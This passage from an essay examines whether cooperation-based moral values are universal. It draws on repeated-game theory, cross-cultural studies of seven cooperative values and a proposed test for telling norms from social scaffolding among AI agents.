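The last condition suggests why a value might be more than a calculation. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out exactly when theft would benefit it, and might cooperate all its life without having anything a moral philosopher would call a value.

Most of these conditions make cooperation easier without determining its terms. Under the folk theorem, a strong player and a weak one can still sustain cooperation, though the strong player's higher minmax payoff rules out some terms the weak one would prefer. Millidge calls forgiving tit-for-tat the optimal strategy for repeated dilemmas, but no strategy is best against all opponents, and penance also does well when players make mistakes.

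One critic of the talk replies that evolution could have solved the same problems in several ways, so a species of tool users could have social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another grants that machines might develop trust, reputations and coalitions, but sees no reason to expect the coalitions to include people. This critic points out that corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. This objection is hard to answer from the theory of repeated games, because players gain nothing by cooperating with someone who can neither help nor harm them.

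### Seven kinds of cooperation

The best evidence for shared moral content comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They drew on game theory and biology to predict that every culture would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession.

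They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of these behaviours and found 962, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to read the texts. Curry worked on both studies, but the number of societies makes it hard to dismiss the pattern as an accident of sampling.

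The seven kinds are very broad, however. Reciprocity includes gratitude and making amends, but also revenge. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge and 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate. So societies that all value reciprocity can still disagree about whether a victim should accept compensation or kill the offender's brother.

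Helping one's group includes adopting local conventions. If every society teaches this and the conventions differ, the shared value itself helps to keep the societies different. Bravery leads people to stand firm in a conflict and deference leads them to give way, so a society that values both still has to decide who should do which. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the values can conflict and suggest that people then judge an act by whether it promotes some larger form of cooperation.

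Fairness is just as flexible. In the theory, one way to resolve a dispute over a divisible resource is to split it in proportion to the parties' bargaining power. Equally powerful parties would get equal shares, but a landowner with many would-be tenants could keep most of the harvest. A tenant therefore can't predict their share from knowing only that the split will be fair.

Such coarse values may also be a poor guide to what individuals do, a problem stated in the title of *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, which covers Curry's theory among others. The seven values may not make up all of morality either. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which underlies many rules about purity, and *Trust and Cooperation* raises the question of whether cooperation is the only purpose of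 ethics. If large parts of morality have other purposes, agreement about cooperation would leave even more room for moral differences.

### When a universal regularity is not a norm

Anagnou and Salge define norms in a way that rules out a universal one from the start. They wrote their November 2026 paper to help researchers look for norms among AI systems without assuming that these systems think as people do, and their definition applies equally to people and animals. It has three parts:

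1. The members of a community behave in a regular way.
2. They maintain the regularity socially. They can affect each other, they act as if they have something at stake, and they can reward or punish each other by changing it.
3. Other communities in similar conditions could settle on a different regularity.

Each part has a test. For the first, researchers check whether behaviour becomes less varied across the population. For the second, they remove people's means of rewarding and punishing each other and see whether the regularity disappears. A regularity that survives can still count if the community used to maintain it through rewards and punishments and people have since internalized it. For the third, they run the system many times.

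Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same waterhole, but only because there is no other water. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding. They call it social scaffolding when members do put pressure on each other but every community ends up with the same behavior. Their example is high-frequency trading, in which each firm loses money if its rivals react faster. A special cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip for a signal from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No market settles on a slower pace, because the first firm to speed up would profit and the others have no way to punish it.

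By this definition, a cooperative rule that every civilization reached would be social scaffolding. This is partly a choice of words, since the rule would be just as universal and useful under another name. But the distinction helps us look for causes. If every community reaches the same rule, the explanation should lie in the structure of the interaction or in what the learners share, but if communities differ, we also need to know their histories.

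Whether a behaviour counts as a norm or as social scaffolding depends on how specifically we describe it. Suppose every village punishes people who break the local crop-sharing rule, but the shares vary. Punishing rule-breakers would be scaffolding, while giving the tenant half would be a norm. Group size can matter too. Anagnou and Salge conclude that a name chosen by language models is a norm in a small population, where it varies from run to run, and social scaffolding in a very large one, where it doesn't.

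The third test counts only outcomes that communities reach from similar starting points. A stable alternative that no population ever reaches doesn't make a regularity a norm. Many of the folk theorem's equilibria may be like this. The theorem proves that they could last, but an experimenter has to run the game repeatedly to find out whether any group would reach them.

### Whether enforcement logic can guide action

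Someone who understands only the enforcement logic knows that a lasting rule needs a penalty for breaking it, but doesn't know which rule to follow. Enforcement can sustain either the unfair norm that gives two players 1.5 and 4 or the equal one that gives them 3 each. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can also sustain a custom that harms everybody. The sceptic in *Dialogue* sets a demanding standard, that any claimed natural abstraction of goodness should help answer practical questions, such as what would make one constitution strictly better than another. The enforcement logic doesn't meet this standard, because good and bad constitutions can both last.

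The broad verdicts in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* don't narrow the choice much either. The essay predicts that respondents from different civilizations would call mutually beneficial trade good and stealing bad. But the unfair norm is mutually beneficial compared with constant defection, since 1.5 is more than 1. It also isn't stealing under the essay's definition, which requires an act that upsets people's expectations about who controls what, and excludes stable predation and parasitism. The unfair norm doesn't upset those expectations, because a player who has always received the smaller share expects to receive it again.

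The essay also suggests selecting norms that work between groups, and between groups of groups, as well as within them. This would count against a norm that forbids theft at home and encourages raids abroad. It would not help two communities choose between one round of penance and two, because either rule would work at every scale if everyone adopted it.

Efficiency and fairness narrow the set further. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, efficiency leaves only payoffs on the two outer edges of the kite, and fairness, in the sense of equal payoffs, leaves only the line from 1 each to 3 each. These meet only at 3 each. There is also reason to expect pressure toward both, since evolution with rare mistakes favours efficient play, and Wang and Wu's learners settle on equal shares when they all follow the same rule.

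The answer is this neat because the two players are in identical positions. Suppose instead that two people can earn 10 by working together, while one of them could earn 4 alone and the other nothing. They could split the 10 equally and take 5 each, or split the 6 that working together adds and take 7 and 3. Either division could be considered fair, and both are equally efficient because they distribute the full 10.

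*Resource Rational Contractualism* argues that much of moral thinking consists of finding mutually beneficial agreements with limited time and mental effort. If this is right, people everywhere may look for agreements in similar ways. They could still reach different ones, because more than one agreement can leave each person better off than working alone.

Even when 3 each is the only acceptable outcome, players still have to decide how to respond to a defection. One round of penance, two rounds of penance and generous tit-for-tat can all sustain that outcome among patient players, and all three keep the average payoff close to 3 when mistakes are very rare. Fairness and efficiency can therefore determine how much each player gets without determining which norm secures it.
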